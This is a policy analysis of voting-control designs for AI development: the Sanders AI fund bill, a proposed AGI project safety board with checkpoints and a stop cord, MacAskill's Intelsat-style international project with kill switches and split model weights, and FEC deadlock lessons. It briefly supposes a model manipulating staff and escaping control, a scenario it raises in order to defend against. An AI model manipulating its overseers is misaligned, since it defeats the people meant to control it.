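Even if the commission works, every other shareholder might oppose it. Delaware companies ordinarily elect directors by plurality, with each share carrying one vote for each open seat. If the fund and the private shareholders back rival slates, every candidate gets the same number of votes, nobody wins, and the old directors remain. At the first election after the tax, private shareholders would have chosen those directors, so a tie would favor existing management. Either side could also block a merger or a charter change, each of which normally needs more than half of all voting shares.

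In a company with many shareholders, a few would probably abstain or side with the commission. The commission's slate would then win every seat, unless the company's rules reserved seats for particular holders or let shareholders concentrate their votes on fewer candidates. That is far more than the "50% representation" Sanders spoke of in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax* (2026) also took the bill to mean board seats in proportion to the government's stake. But the bill directs the commission to seek "the largest number" of seats its shares entitle it to, which could be all of them.

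Two other provisions could give the government a majority stake. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough stock to raise the government's share to 60%. A company that bought back its own shares would also increase the fund's percentage. If the fund held 100 of a company's 200 outstanding shares and the company bought back 10 from private owners, the fund would own 52.6% of the remaining 190.

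If a deadlock did persist, the Court of Chancery could appoint a custodian under section 226 of Delaware's corporation law. It can do so when shareholders are too divided to replace directors whose terms have expired, or when a split board threatens the business with irreparable harm and the shareholders cannot end the split. A custodian usually keeps the company running, but the court can also order a sale, as it did in 2015 with TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree. The state's supreme court upheld that order in 2017.

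At an AI developer, this could give one person chosen by a state judge the deciding vote on a dangerous release. The bill's lists, party cap and conflict rules would not apply to the judge's choice. No court has yet decided how to treat a federal commission that opposes such an appointment.

### The fund's directors

Commissioners could not sit on company boards but would designate representatives, who would have to pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so a representative could justify voting for or against a new model that might make hospitals safer but put thousands of people out of work.

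The bill also protects these directors from liability when they advance the goals at the company's expense. Without this protection, shareholders might sue a director who opposed a profitable but dangerous release. But it would also make it harder to sue a director who damaged the company as a favor to the president and claimed to be protecting public safety. American Action Forum reads the protection as also covering private directors who vote the same way.

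The bill's party cap, fixed terms and conflict rules apply to commissioners but not to the directors they designate. The bill does not bar a director from leaving the board for a well-paid job at the same company.

The bill's disclosure rules also fail to cover what happens on company boards. At least once a quarter, the commission must publish a record of how it voted its shares, but shareholders do not ordinarily vote on what to train or release. An annual report must describe the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but the bill bars commissioners from those boards, so there would be no such positions to describe. This looks like a drafting mistake, and replacing "commissioner" with "representative" would mostly fix it. Under the current text, a commissioner could phone one of the fund's directors about a pending release without creating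 any public record.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth and be able to refuse harmful developments. He told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He also said they would answer to the public, which nobody in the industry does today. Schena (2026) reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that about seven in ten people in a June survey said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, doubts that today's Washington has the consensus, discipline and strong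 governance to run one well.

The fund's payments could also give commissioners of both parties a reason to approve a lucrative release despite doubts about its safety. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, and 5% of that each year would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. He expects the payments to come from company dividends, though he told reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

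American Action Forum is most concerned about competition. The fund would have directors at every major AI company, all with the same goals, and they would probably vote alike. The think tank compares this to interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies, and which Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, prohibits. The commission could send different people to each board, but the same seven commissioners would still have chosen them all. American Action Forum overstates the law when it describes common ownership itself as generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in rival companies. But those funds do not usually appoint their own directors with a shared list of goals, so its concern about the boards still holds.

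The bill tries to address this by forbidding the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, or in any way that has that effect. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the directors' goals are identical. The ban could also defeat one of the main purposes of public control. If the commission thought a certain kind of model was too dangerous to release, it would want every developer to withhold it, but voting for that at each company could count as illegal coordination. Stopping only one company would send its customers to a rival. The bill needs an exception for safety decisions, with a recorded vote each time the commission uses it.

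American Action Forum also warns that private directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation, and that suppliers might compete for the White House's favor instead of making better products. Other critics reject public ownership more broadly. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill could make milder proposals, which it also opposes, more acceptable. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees that AI's most urgent risk is the concentration of power among technology oligarchs but favors a different remedy.

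### Status

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed one sponsor and no further action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled another bill, which would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so the government could block a release without owning any shares. That bill also faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

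## Proposals for a government AGI project run by a voting board

The Sanders bill would leave AI development inside private companies and change who votes their shares. A government could instead move the most advanced work into a single government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should do that, but proposes safeguards in case it does. The main safeguard is a board of civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, that would have to approve each risky step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers at Forethought have proposed an international project in which governments would cast weighted votes.

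### Four checkpoints and a stop cord

The project's technical teams would have to win a supermajority of the board at four points:

- Before pre-training, the main phase of training.
- After pre-training, before the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks and adds safety features.
- Before internal deployment, for example to speed up the project's own research.
- Before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

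Each time, the teams would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to go on. Resuming a run after a pause would also take a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for reversible matters, such as adopting a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the board's size or what fraction counts as a supermajority, so the examples below assume seven members and a five-vote rule.

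If the teams cannot make their safety case, the project pauses, even if the only problem is that nobody knows how to show that such a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that such pauses are likely, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make watertight safety cases for them.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking a designated colleague to halt it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's internal monitors, and a credible concern would reach the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. One precedent is Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord that stops it. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that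 a saboteur could abuse this power. Staff could instead have the right to request a pause, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

The president could also order a halt alone, but only the board could order a restart. If resuming takes five votes of seven, a president with three loyal members could make any pause permanent.

### Decisions the board would not make

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board, as far as possible, to judging technical safety. The board could stop the project from training or using a model, but would not decide how the country used the model against its adversaries or how to negotiate with them after a pause. Those decisions would go to the wider policy establishment and a separate geopolitics division. She argues that a handful of people with authority over both the country's most capable model and its strategic uses would hold too much power.

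She admits that the distinction is unclear. Members who fear a rival may tolerate more risk without noticing. A model that makes accurate forecasts for the government might still do harm if other countries reacted badly to them.

The limit also excludes much of the danger that a multi-key design is meant to address. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the concentration of power in a government project outside the scope of her proposals, though she says it deserves serious attention and lists an internal coup among the crises to plan for. Suppose a president wanted an approved model to search the private messages of political opponents. Access to the messages would be a new permission, so the board would have to vote on it. But the members would be judging only whether the model would stay under control, and a model that reliably obeyed a bad order would pass that test. A member who voted no because of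 the purpose of the search would be exceeding the board's authority.

One fix would be to require anyone requesting access to state the purpose, and to require approval from a second body, perhaps a panel of judges, for any use against the country's own citizens. The board would keep its narrow role, and the president would still need permission.

### The nuclear safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse's main model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

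Expertise would be harder to define for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. A president who considered those risks overblown could probably fill the board with eminent researchers who agreed, without breaking an expertise rule.

She would depart from the nuclear model by making the AGI board's decisions binding. The DNFSB can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing but may reject.

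The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has twice lost its quorum since 2023. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that the board had not had all five members since 2017. It needs three for a quorum, which it lacked from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost again in January 2025. That October another member's term ended, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026. In November the White House had yet to nominate enough people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

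The board's rules on terms made the shortage worse. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had already lost nearly two years of hers when she was sworn in. Members could once stay on after their terms ended. In 2018 outside reviewers blamed the agency's troubles on feuding board members, and Congress responded by barring members from staying on except to preserve a quorum. The board no longer had a quorum by October 2025, so the exception didn't apply and the acting chair had to leave.

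About 110 staff can continue the technical work, but the board cannot hold hearings or issue formal recommendations without a quorum. In January 2026 it reached a full year without one, after which the law lets it do little more than give non-binding advice, according to GAO.

Energy Department officials told the auditors that the board's status made no difference to their daily dealings with it. However, *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) reported that the department explicitly denied eight of the board's requests for access in the first half of 2026. Some of these denials took away access that the staff had long had. The board lacked the information to evaluate the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that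 the board also could not get unredacted reports from top officials or schedules of highly hazardous work.

The missing quorum may not have caused these refusals, since the department is also trying to increase weapons production and so has a separate motive to avoid scrutiny. Either way, they happened even though the board had a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI board a similar right, with the same access as contractors who work on site. The nuclear case suggests that this right needs an enforcer outside the executive branch, such as a court that can order disclosure within days. Otherwise managers could get the board's approval by withholding worrying test results, and the voting record would not reveal the omission.

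A weapons plant keeps operating when its safety board lacks a quorum, but the AGI project would have to stop at its next checkpoint. A president who wanted the project to continue would therefore have a strong reason to fill the board's empty seats, and to fill them with allies. This incentive depends on the law defining the supermajority as a share of all seats. If the law counted only sitting members, a sole remaining member like Lee could approve continuation alone.

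### Intelsat's weighted votes

An international project would add keyholders that no president appoints. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, takes its voting rules from Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Members invested in the system and earned returns. Their votes depended on their expected use of it, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The estimate included long domestic calls, so calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

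The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%. It could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. But for fourteen important kinds of decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply the extra votes by themselves.

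The Europeans together held the remaining 31.4%. Opponents needed more than 27.4% to deny the United States its extra 12.5%, so the Europeans had enough. After 60 days, opponents needed more than 31.4%, just above the Europeans' share. If the other three sided with the United States, Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not prevent them.

Most decisions were unanimous, perhaps because the Americans compromised before votes or because their partners saw no point in opposing them. The United States also had influence that did not depend on votes. COMSAT, a private American company with three directors appointed by the president, managed the network and had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed the agreement.

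A permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. With 40%, a country cannot win a majority vote alone, but it can block any decision that needs more than 60%. The agreement also created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

The Americans expected their technological lead to shrink, so from the start they accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control over the early choices. This trade would be much worse for allies in an AGI project, where the early choices may be the ones that matter. MacAskill's later draft treaty can delay the permanent arrangements until five years after the project develops AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies might have little bargaining power.

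They would start in a stronger position than in 1964, though. Europe had no satellite technology that the Americans needed, while the most advanced AI chips depend on manufacturing in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. This advantage would also fade once the United States had bought enough chips or learned to make its own.

### The 2026 draft

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by MacAskill, applies the Intelsat model in detail. He calls its specifics almost certainly wrong and offers them so that others can criticize them. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Major decisions, including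 when to deploy a model and what principles to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

| Rule | Can the United States act alone? | Can it block alone? | Who else can block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary decisions | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Intelsat 1964, important decisions | No, it needs another 12.5% | Yes | Members with more than 27.4% |
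| Intelsat 1964, some of these after 60 days | No, it needs another 8.5% | Yes | Members with more than 31.4% |
| 2026 draft, ordinary decisions | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| 2026 draft, major decisions | No, it needs five other founders and two thirds of the votes | Yes | Any four founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |

No single ally would have a veto, whereas each of the three states behind URENCO has one. The founders' test would protect the allies only if it were in the treaty. The draft treaty text attached to the note omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If the treaty counted only voting equity, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points offered to outsiders, the American share would rise to 52 out of 78, exactly two thirds. The United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending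 the treaty.

MacAskill also proposes safeguards in case the United States ignored the votes and seized the project after creating AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), split them among the founders and require six founders to agree to decrypt them. This would make a model much harder to steal until the founders first agreed to use it. The protection would then be weaker, because a model usually has to be decrypted to run and half the computers would be in the United States.

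MacAskill favors an international project over an American one mainly because it would constrain the power of any one country, which would reduce the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI. He concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic and could fall behind competitors. He also worries that any central project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

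### A research model with a rival close behind

Suppose an American project has trained a model that could do much of the project's AI research, and a foreign rival appears to be a few months behind. The safety case is incomplete, but the managers want to use the model to design its successor.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules require a supermajority for internal deployment, so three doubters on a board of seven could block it. They should refuse if the safety case is incomplete, whatever the rival is doing. She would let the board approve internal use for only some purposes, such as safety research. She also wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's work, since research that moves 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

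However, ignoring the rival altogether is hard to defend. In the earlier example based on Sah's formula, where a dangerous release did ten times as much harm as a safe one did good, the best rule was five votes of seven. If a close rival makes each safe release five times as valuable, the best rule becomes four votes. A board that took the rival into account might therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence of safety.

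The difficulty is that somebody has to estimate how close the rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that they had rushed because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who track rivals from the people who build the model, to remove one incentive to exaggerate. But she suggests that the trackers could sit in the Department of Defense, which answers to the president. If the estimate will affect the vote, the board should be able to see the evidence and question the analysts.

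In MacAskill's project, the United States would need five allies to agree to a deployment. His draft does not say whether "deploy" includes internal use. If managers could classify the model's research work as part of development, the United States could approve that work with its own majority. MacAskill hopes to avoid time pressure by making the project so large that it has months to spare. Members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The plan would already have failed if a rival were still close behind.

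Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, oppose a national project altogether. They think one that races for global dominance carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and would rather build the means for an international halt. A voting board could reduce the risk of loss of control by refusing consent. It would do much less to reduce the risk of war, because an American board would do little to reassure a foreign government that fears American dominance.

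### Emergency exceptions

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal includes no emergency procedure for going ahead without the board's approval. Congress might well add one, since a president would be reluctant to sign a law that let three experts hold the country back in an arms race. How much protection remained would depend on who could invoke the procedure and how many votes it still required.

Take the earlier board of seven, whose members each had a 30% chance of capture, and add a president with the same chance.

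| Rule for going ahead | Chance of a captured approval |
|---|---|
| Five votes, no exception | 2.9% |
| Five votes, or four if the president declares an emergency | 5.8% |
| Five votes, or the president alone in an emergency | 32.0% |

A captured approval is about eleven times as likely if the president can act alone, but only twice as likely if he can just lower the threshold by one vote. These figures assume that the president's capture is independent of the members', which is optimistic if he chose them.

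Intelsat's 60-day rule was a milder kind of exception because it reduced the number of allied votes the United States needed without removing the need for them. Its weakness was that the side that wanted to go ahead could wait for the 60 days to pass. Sixty days might also be too long for an AGI project, but a shorter deadline would give the board less time to examine the safety case.

A time limit on the exception would help less than it does with a pause. If the president could deploy a model for two weeks without the usual votes, the model might help design its successor in that time, and the project would still know the results after the permission expired. The law could require five votes before anyone used research from those two weeks to train another model, but the board would need detailed records to identify that research.

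The definition of an emergency matters just as much. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a national project would aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries do. If having a close rival were enough to invoke the emergency exception, the exception could apply from the project's first day.

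## The US Federal Election Commission: equal party seats and a four-vote rule

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US federal campaign finance law, divides control between the parties more strictly than either AI proposal would. No party may hold more than three of its six seats. The commission needs four votes to investigate anyone, impose a penalty or make a rule, so when each major party has three seats, neither can act alone. It has worked this way for about fifty years, leaving a long record of how often the parties agree and what happens when they don't.

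### Origins after Watergate

Congress created the commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal and controversies over fundraising for presidential campaigns. Originally, the president, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore each chose two commissioners (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, 2025). In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not let Congress make such appointments. Congress then gave the president all six appointments, with the Senate's consent. Party leaders still suggest names, but only by custom.

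Neither party wanted the other to control enforcement. Even supporters of strict enforcement urged Congress not to let the commission become "a tool for harassment by future imperial Presidents", according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Institute for Free Speech* (Yeates, 2026), a court filing that defends the four-vote rule.

The commission's party cap, like the one in the Sanders bill, reserves no seats for the other major party. Steven Walther, who left the commission in 2022, called himself an independent, although the Senate's Democratic leader had recommended him and he often voted with the Democrats. A president with a cooperative Senate could gain a fourth vote by appointing an independent who sides with the president's party.

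Party loyalty also reduces the number of independent keyholders. In the earlier example, each member has a 30% chance of capture. If six members vote independently under a four-vote rule, captured members can pass a decision alone 7.0% of the time and block one 25.6% of the time. If each party's three members always vote together, and each party has a 30% chance of capture, those figures rise to 9%, the chance that both parties are captured, and 51%, the chance that at least one is.

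### One complaint, from filing to a tie

In 2018 End Citizens United, a left-leaning political action committee, filed a complaint about Rick Scott, a Florida Republican who won a Senate seat that year. It alleged that he had become a candidate nearly a year before he registered as one, according to Justia's *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* (2024). The law sets out these steps for such a complaint:

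1. The commission has five days to check the complaint and notify the accused, who has 15 days to reply.
2. Staff lawyers recommend whether to proceed. The commission needs four votes to find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law and open an investigation.
3. After the investigation, it needs four votes to find probable cause.
4. It needs four votes to approve a settlement.
5. If settlement talks fail, it needs four votes to sue.

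If the lawyers recommend an investigation and all six commissioners vote with their party, the result is 3–3 and the case stops at step 2. Nobody collects the documents and testimony that might have persuaded a fourth commissioner. The Investigative Reporting Workshop described this as a consistent pattern in high-profile cases, with Republicans opposing the investigations the staff recommended.

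### How often votes deadlock

Published rates of split votes for roughly the same period run from 10% to 69%, mainly because they count different things. Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, set out the definitions in *Supplemental Responses*, their 2023 answers to a House committee. They looked at 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session after 1 April 2019 and closed by 1 May 2023, and called a vote split if no position won four votes. Another 168 cases never reached a closed session because at least four commissioners agreed in a single vote. Including these cases lowers both rates.

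| Type of case | Number | Share of the 451 discussed in closed session | Share of all 619 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one split vote | 289 | 64% | 46.7% |
| Every vote split, apart from the vote to close the file | 64 | 14% | 10.3% |

The House committee's definition also counted any motion that failed to win four votes in favor, even if four members voted against it. That raises the figure from 64% to 69%, but it can be misleading. For example, commissioners rejected one such motion, to dismiss a case, by 5–1 and then voted unanimously to pursue the case, which ended in a substantial penalty.

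The share of cases with at least one split vote fell from 85% in the last nine months of 2019 to 69% in 2021 and 50% in early 2023, though the last figure covers only 22 cases. The 2019 share was high partly because vacancies left the commission with only four members until the end of August that year, so a single dissent was enough to split a vote.

Evidence on the longer trend is weaker. A former Democratic appointee calculated that under 5% of enforcement votes deadlocked in 2006 and more than 30% a decade later, according to an article quoted on Election Law Blog. These figures are shares of votes, so they cannot be compared directly with the shares of cases above. Nine Republican former commissioners denied that deadlocks had increased.

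The lower figures in the table are the better measure of how often the commission failed to agree on anything of substance. They still understate the problem, because they leave out cases where members split on a serious charge but agreed on a minor one. They also count a late report the same as a multimillion-dollar violation. Sean Cooksey, one of the three Republicans, insisted as chairman in 2024 that the commission was "not structurally deadlocked", according to Covington's *FEC Year in Review 2024* (2025). That is true of most cases, according to the commissioners' own numbers.

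### How a tie becomes a dismissal

The commission cannot pursue a complaint without four votes, so a tie normally ends the case. The members who voted against enforcement then write a statement of reasons, which courts treat as the commission's explanation. Lawyers call these members the controlling commissioners, although they may be only three of the six.

Congress allowed complainants to ask a court to find a dismissal unlawful and, if the commission doesn't correct it, to sue the accused themselves. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., largely blocked such challenges in two cases named *CREW v. FEC*, brought by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). In 2018 it held that courts cannot review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to choose which violations are worth pursuing. In 2021 it applied the rule to dismissals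 based only partly on discretion. Three commissioners can therefore block a case and, by citing discretion in their statement, prevent a court from examining their legal reasoning.

Judge Neomi Rao defended the rule in 2022, when the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the second case. She wrote in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* that courts cannot review enforcement choices that the law leaves to executive agencies. An agency with limited staff must choose its cases, but her argument is much more convincing when a majority has made the choice. After a tie, half the members have chosen to pursue the case, yet the other half's reasons count as the agency's. CREW's *Amicus* calls this a "superpower" for a partisan non-majority.

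The Scott complaint may still change the rule. The commission dismissed it, citing prosecutorial discretion, and a three-judge panel upheld the dismissal in January 2024. The full court vacated that judgment in October and reheard the case in February 2025. Several judges were skeptical of the existing rule, according to a news report on End Citizens United's *In the News* page. The court had apparently not ruled by January 2026, when Yeates's brief cited only its decision to rehear the case.

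Commissioners who favored enforcement found a way to keep a case open after a tie. Closing a file takes a separate vote, which also needs four members, and these commissioners used to approve it as a formality. From about 2018 some of them, including the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, began refusing to close files. A file then stayed open and confidential, so a court might not know that the commission had voted. If the commission appeared to have done nothing for 120 days, the complainant could sue it for inaction, and it needed four votes to defend itself. If it lost and still did nothing, the complainant could sue the accused directly.

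Yeates considers this a way to evade the four-vote rule by hiding votes. Weintraub argued in the FEC's *Statement on Voting Decisions* (2022) that the commission acts only through its votes and that there are "no magical dismissals". Courts have disagreed about who is right. Either way, the public record could be badly misleading because, according to Yeates, eight finished cases stayed secret for more than a year.

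### When there are too few members to vote

Losing a quorum is more disruptive than deadlock because the commission can no longer settle even the cases on which its members agree. The FEC lost its quorum for about six months in 2008 and twice more between 2019 and 2020, but the loss that began on 1 May 2025 has lasted far longer.

| Departure | Commissioner | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Sean Cooksey (Republican) resigned to work for Vice President Vance | 5 |
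| 31 January 2025 | President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub (Democrat), who disputes his power to do so | 4 |
| 30 April 2025 | Allen Dickerson (Republican) resigned as his term ended | 3 |
| 3 October 2025 | Trey Trainor (Republican) resigned and later ran for Congress | 2 |

Commissioners may stay after their terms end until a successor takes office, but they are not required to. Dickerson could have preserved the quorum by staying.

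Staff still review campaign reports and accept complaints, but the commission cannot resolve cases, issue advisory opinions or make rules, according to Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*. The commission had a quorum for most of the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and it closed 148 enforcement cases that year. In the next three months it closed none, according to enforcement statistics from the FEC (2026). The backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year, according to a CBS News count cited by Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. Nearly a third of those cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking penalties. If they pass it, the accused will avoid civil penalties without any commissioner having voted to dismiss their cases.

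The FEC's rules prevent the remaining members from taking over, because the four-vote requirement stays the same however many seats are empty. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, three commissioners could direct the fund's shares. Directive 10, an internal FEC rule, lets a smaller group approve administrative matters such as some staff appointments, but not if all the votes in favor come from one party. The two remaining members are both Democrats, so they cannot use this power.

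### Disabling the commission by leaving seats empty

A president can keep the commission inactive by nominating nobody, and a Senate majority can do the same by never scheduling a confirmation vote. Commissioners can also do it by resigning, since three resignations from a full commission leave three members, one fewer than the four-vote rule requires. This influence is deniable because no one has to vote against enforcement.

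Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, more than nine months after the commission lost its quorum. The Republican-controlled Senate held no hearing until mid-November, two weeks after the party lost its majority in the midterm elections. The Rules Committee approved both nominees on 1 December in a party-line vote, as Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). Greenwood reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) that the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both. Confirming them would give the commission exactly four members, so any one of them could block a decision that requires four votes.

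The Senate has usually confirmed FEC nominees in bipartisan pairs. This time the White House did not vet the candidate the Democratic leader submitted for Weintraub's seat, according to a letter from eight senators (Senator Alex Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). The senators pointed out that the commission had open matters involving Trump's campaign and associates.

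Trump therefore stood to gain from an inactive commission, but that does not establish why the seats stayed empty. The Senate may have treated the FEC as a low priority during an election year, and ten Republican former commissioners publicly urged it to fill the seats. This uncertainty is part of what makes vacancies useful for disabling an agency, because a senator who delays a nomination can blame a crowded schedule instead of having to defend a vote to abolish the agency.

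The problem also affects public bodies that run businesses. In a June letter, Senate Democrats (2026) complained that the White House was leaving Democratic seats empty across government, including at the Export-Import Bank and on the Postal Service's board of governors. Sanders signed the letter. Eight days later he introduced his AI bill, under which a president could leave seats on the bill's own commission empty in the same way.

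### An enforcer built to fail, or a shield

Critics think the design prevents enforcement of the law. Holman and Winchester argue in *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* that party splits have damaged almost all of the commission's work, including investigations, audits and new rules. Two former commissioners, the Republican Trevor Potter and the Democrat Ann Ravel, complained that Republican members "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican".

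If Potter and Ravel are right, the main problem is that one side wants less enforcement in general and gets it when the vote is tied. Each party protecting its own candidates would be a smaller problem. The four-vote rule treats the parties equally, but it favors people who don't want the commission to act. Members don't always vote as blocs, however. The Democrat Dara Lindenbaum sided with Republicans in several cases, including one about Jeb Bush's presidential campaign in which Weintraub cast the only vote against dismissal, according to Mother Jones.

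Defenders reply that the rules exist to stop one party from punishing the other. An investigation can burden a campaign even if it finds nothing, so they want both parties to agree before it starts. The Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* accuses Potter and another reformer, Adav Noti, of hypocrisy for praising bipartisan enforcement only after Trump won his second term. The reformers' change of emphasis seems reasonable, however, and supports the defenders' point, because a veto looks more valuable when an opponent controls the executive branch.

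Recent events partly support both sides. Trump dismissed the commission's chair and, according to the Democratic senators, issued an executive order intended to strip the agency of its independence. The four-vote rule would still have prevented him from using three Republican commissioners to penalize Democratic campaigns, which is a real protection against capture. But the rule did not ensure that the commission could investigate the president's own side, and the vacancies made such an investigation impossible.

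### The same rule on a company's board

When the FEC deadlocks, the accused person goes unpunished. A tie could have very different effects at an AI developer with a six-member board, three seats for each party and a four-vote rule for every decision, because a company's board has to supervise managers, hire a chief executive and respond to emergencies.

| Proposal that ends in a 3–3 tie | Result |
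|---|---|
| Give a security service a model that will help it monitor political opponents | The service does not get the model |
| Release a new model to the public | The model stays inside the company |
| Replace a chief executive who ignores the board | The chief executive stays |
| Investigate whether managers hid worrying test results | Nobody investigates |
| Withdraw a model that has begun helping criminals | The model remains available |

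The defenders' argument applies well to the first two proposals, where a tie prevents the company from using or spreading a dangerous capability. It applies poorly to the other three, where a tie protects managers or prolongs harm. Opening an investigation should require fewer votes than acting on its findings. Two members might be enough to open an inquiry into test results, for example. The FEC's defenders have good reason to worry about intrusive investigations of private citizens, but a company's managers have no similar claim to be free from their own board's questions.

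FEC staff cannot impose penalties without the commissioners, but a company's managers could keep running it with empty board seats unless its charter required the board's consent. If it did, a president could leave seats empty and offer to fill them in exchange for concessions. To reduce this leverage, the charter could let managers continue security work and existing services without a quorum but forbid new training runs and releases. A long vacancy could still ruin the company if its competitors kept releasing better models.

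## Who may hold a lasting veto under US law

A keyholder can exercise a veto only while in office. For ninety years, Congress could protect members of federal commissions with for-cause removal, which let the president dismiss them for stated failings but not for disagreement. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and probably for dozens of similar bodies. On the same day, the Court kept it for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Older rulings bar Congress from holding a key itself, so the designers of a federal AI holding have few options left for a keyholder whom the president cannot dismiss at will.

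### The two dismissed commissioners

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse them of any failing. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against President Roosevelt's dismissal of a conservative FTC commissioner. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and involved "no part of the executive power".

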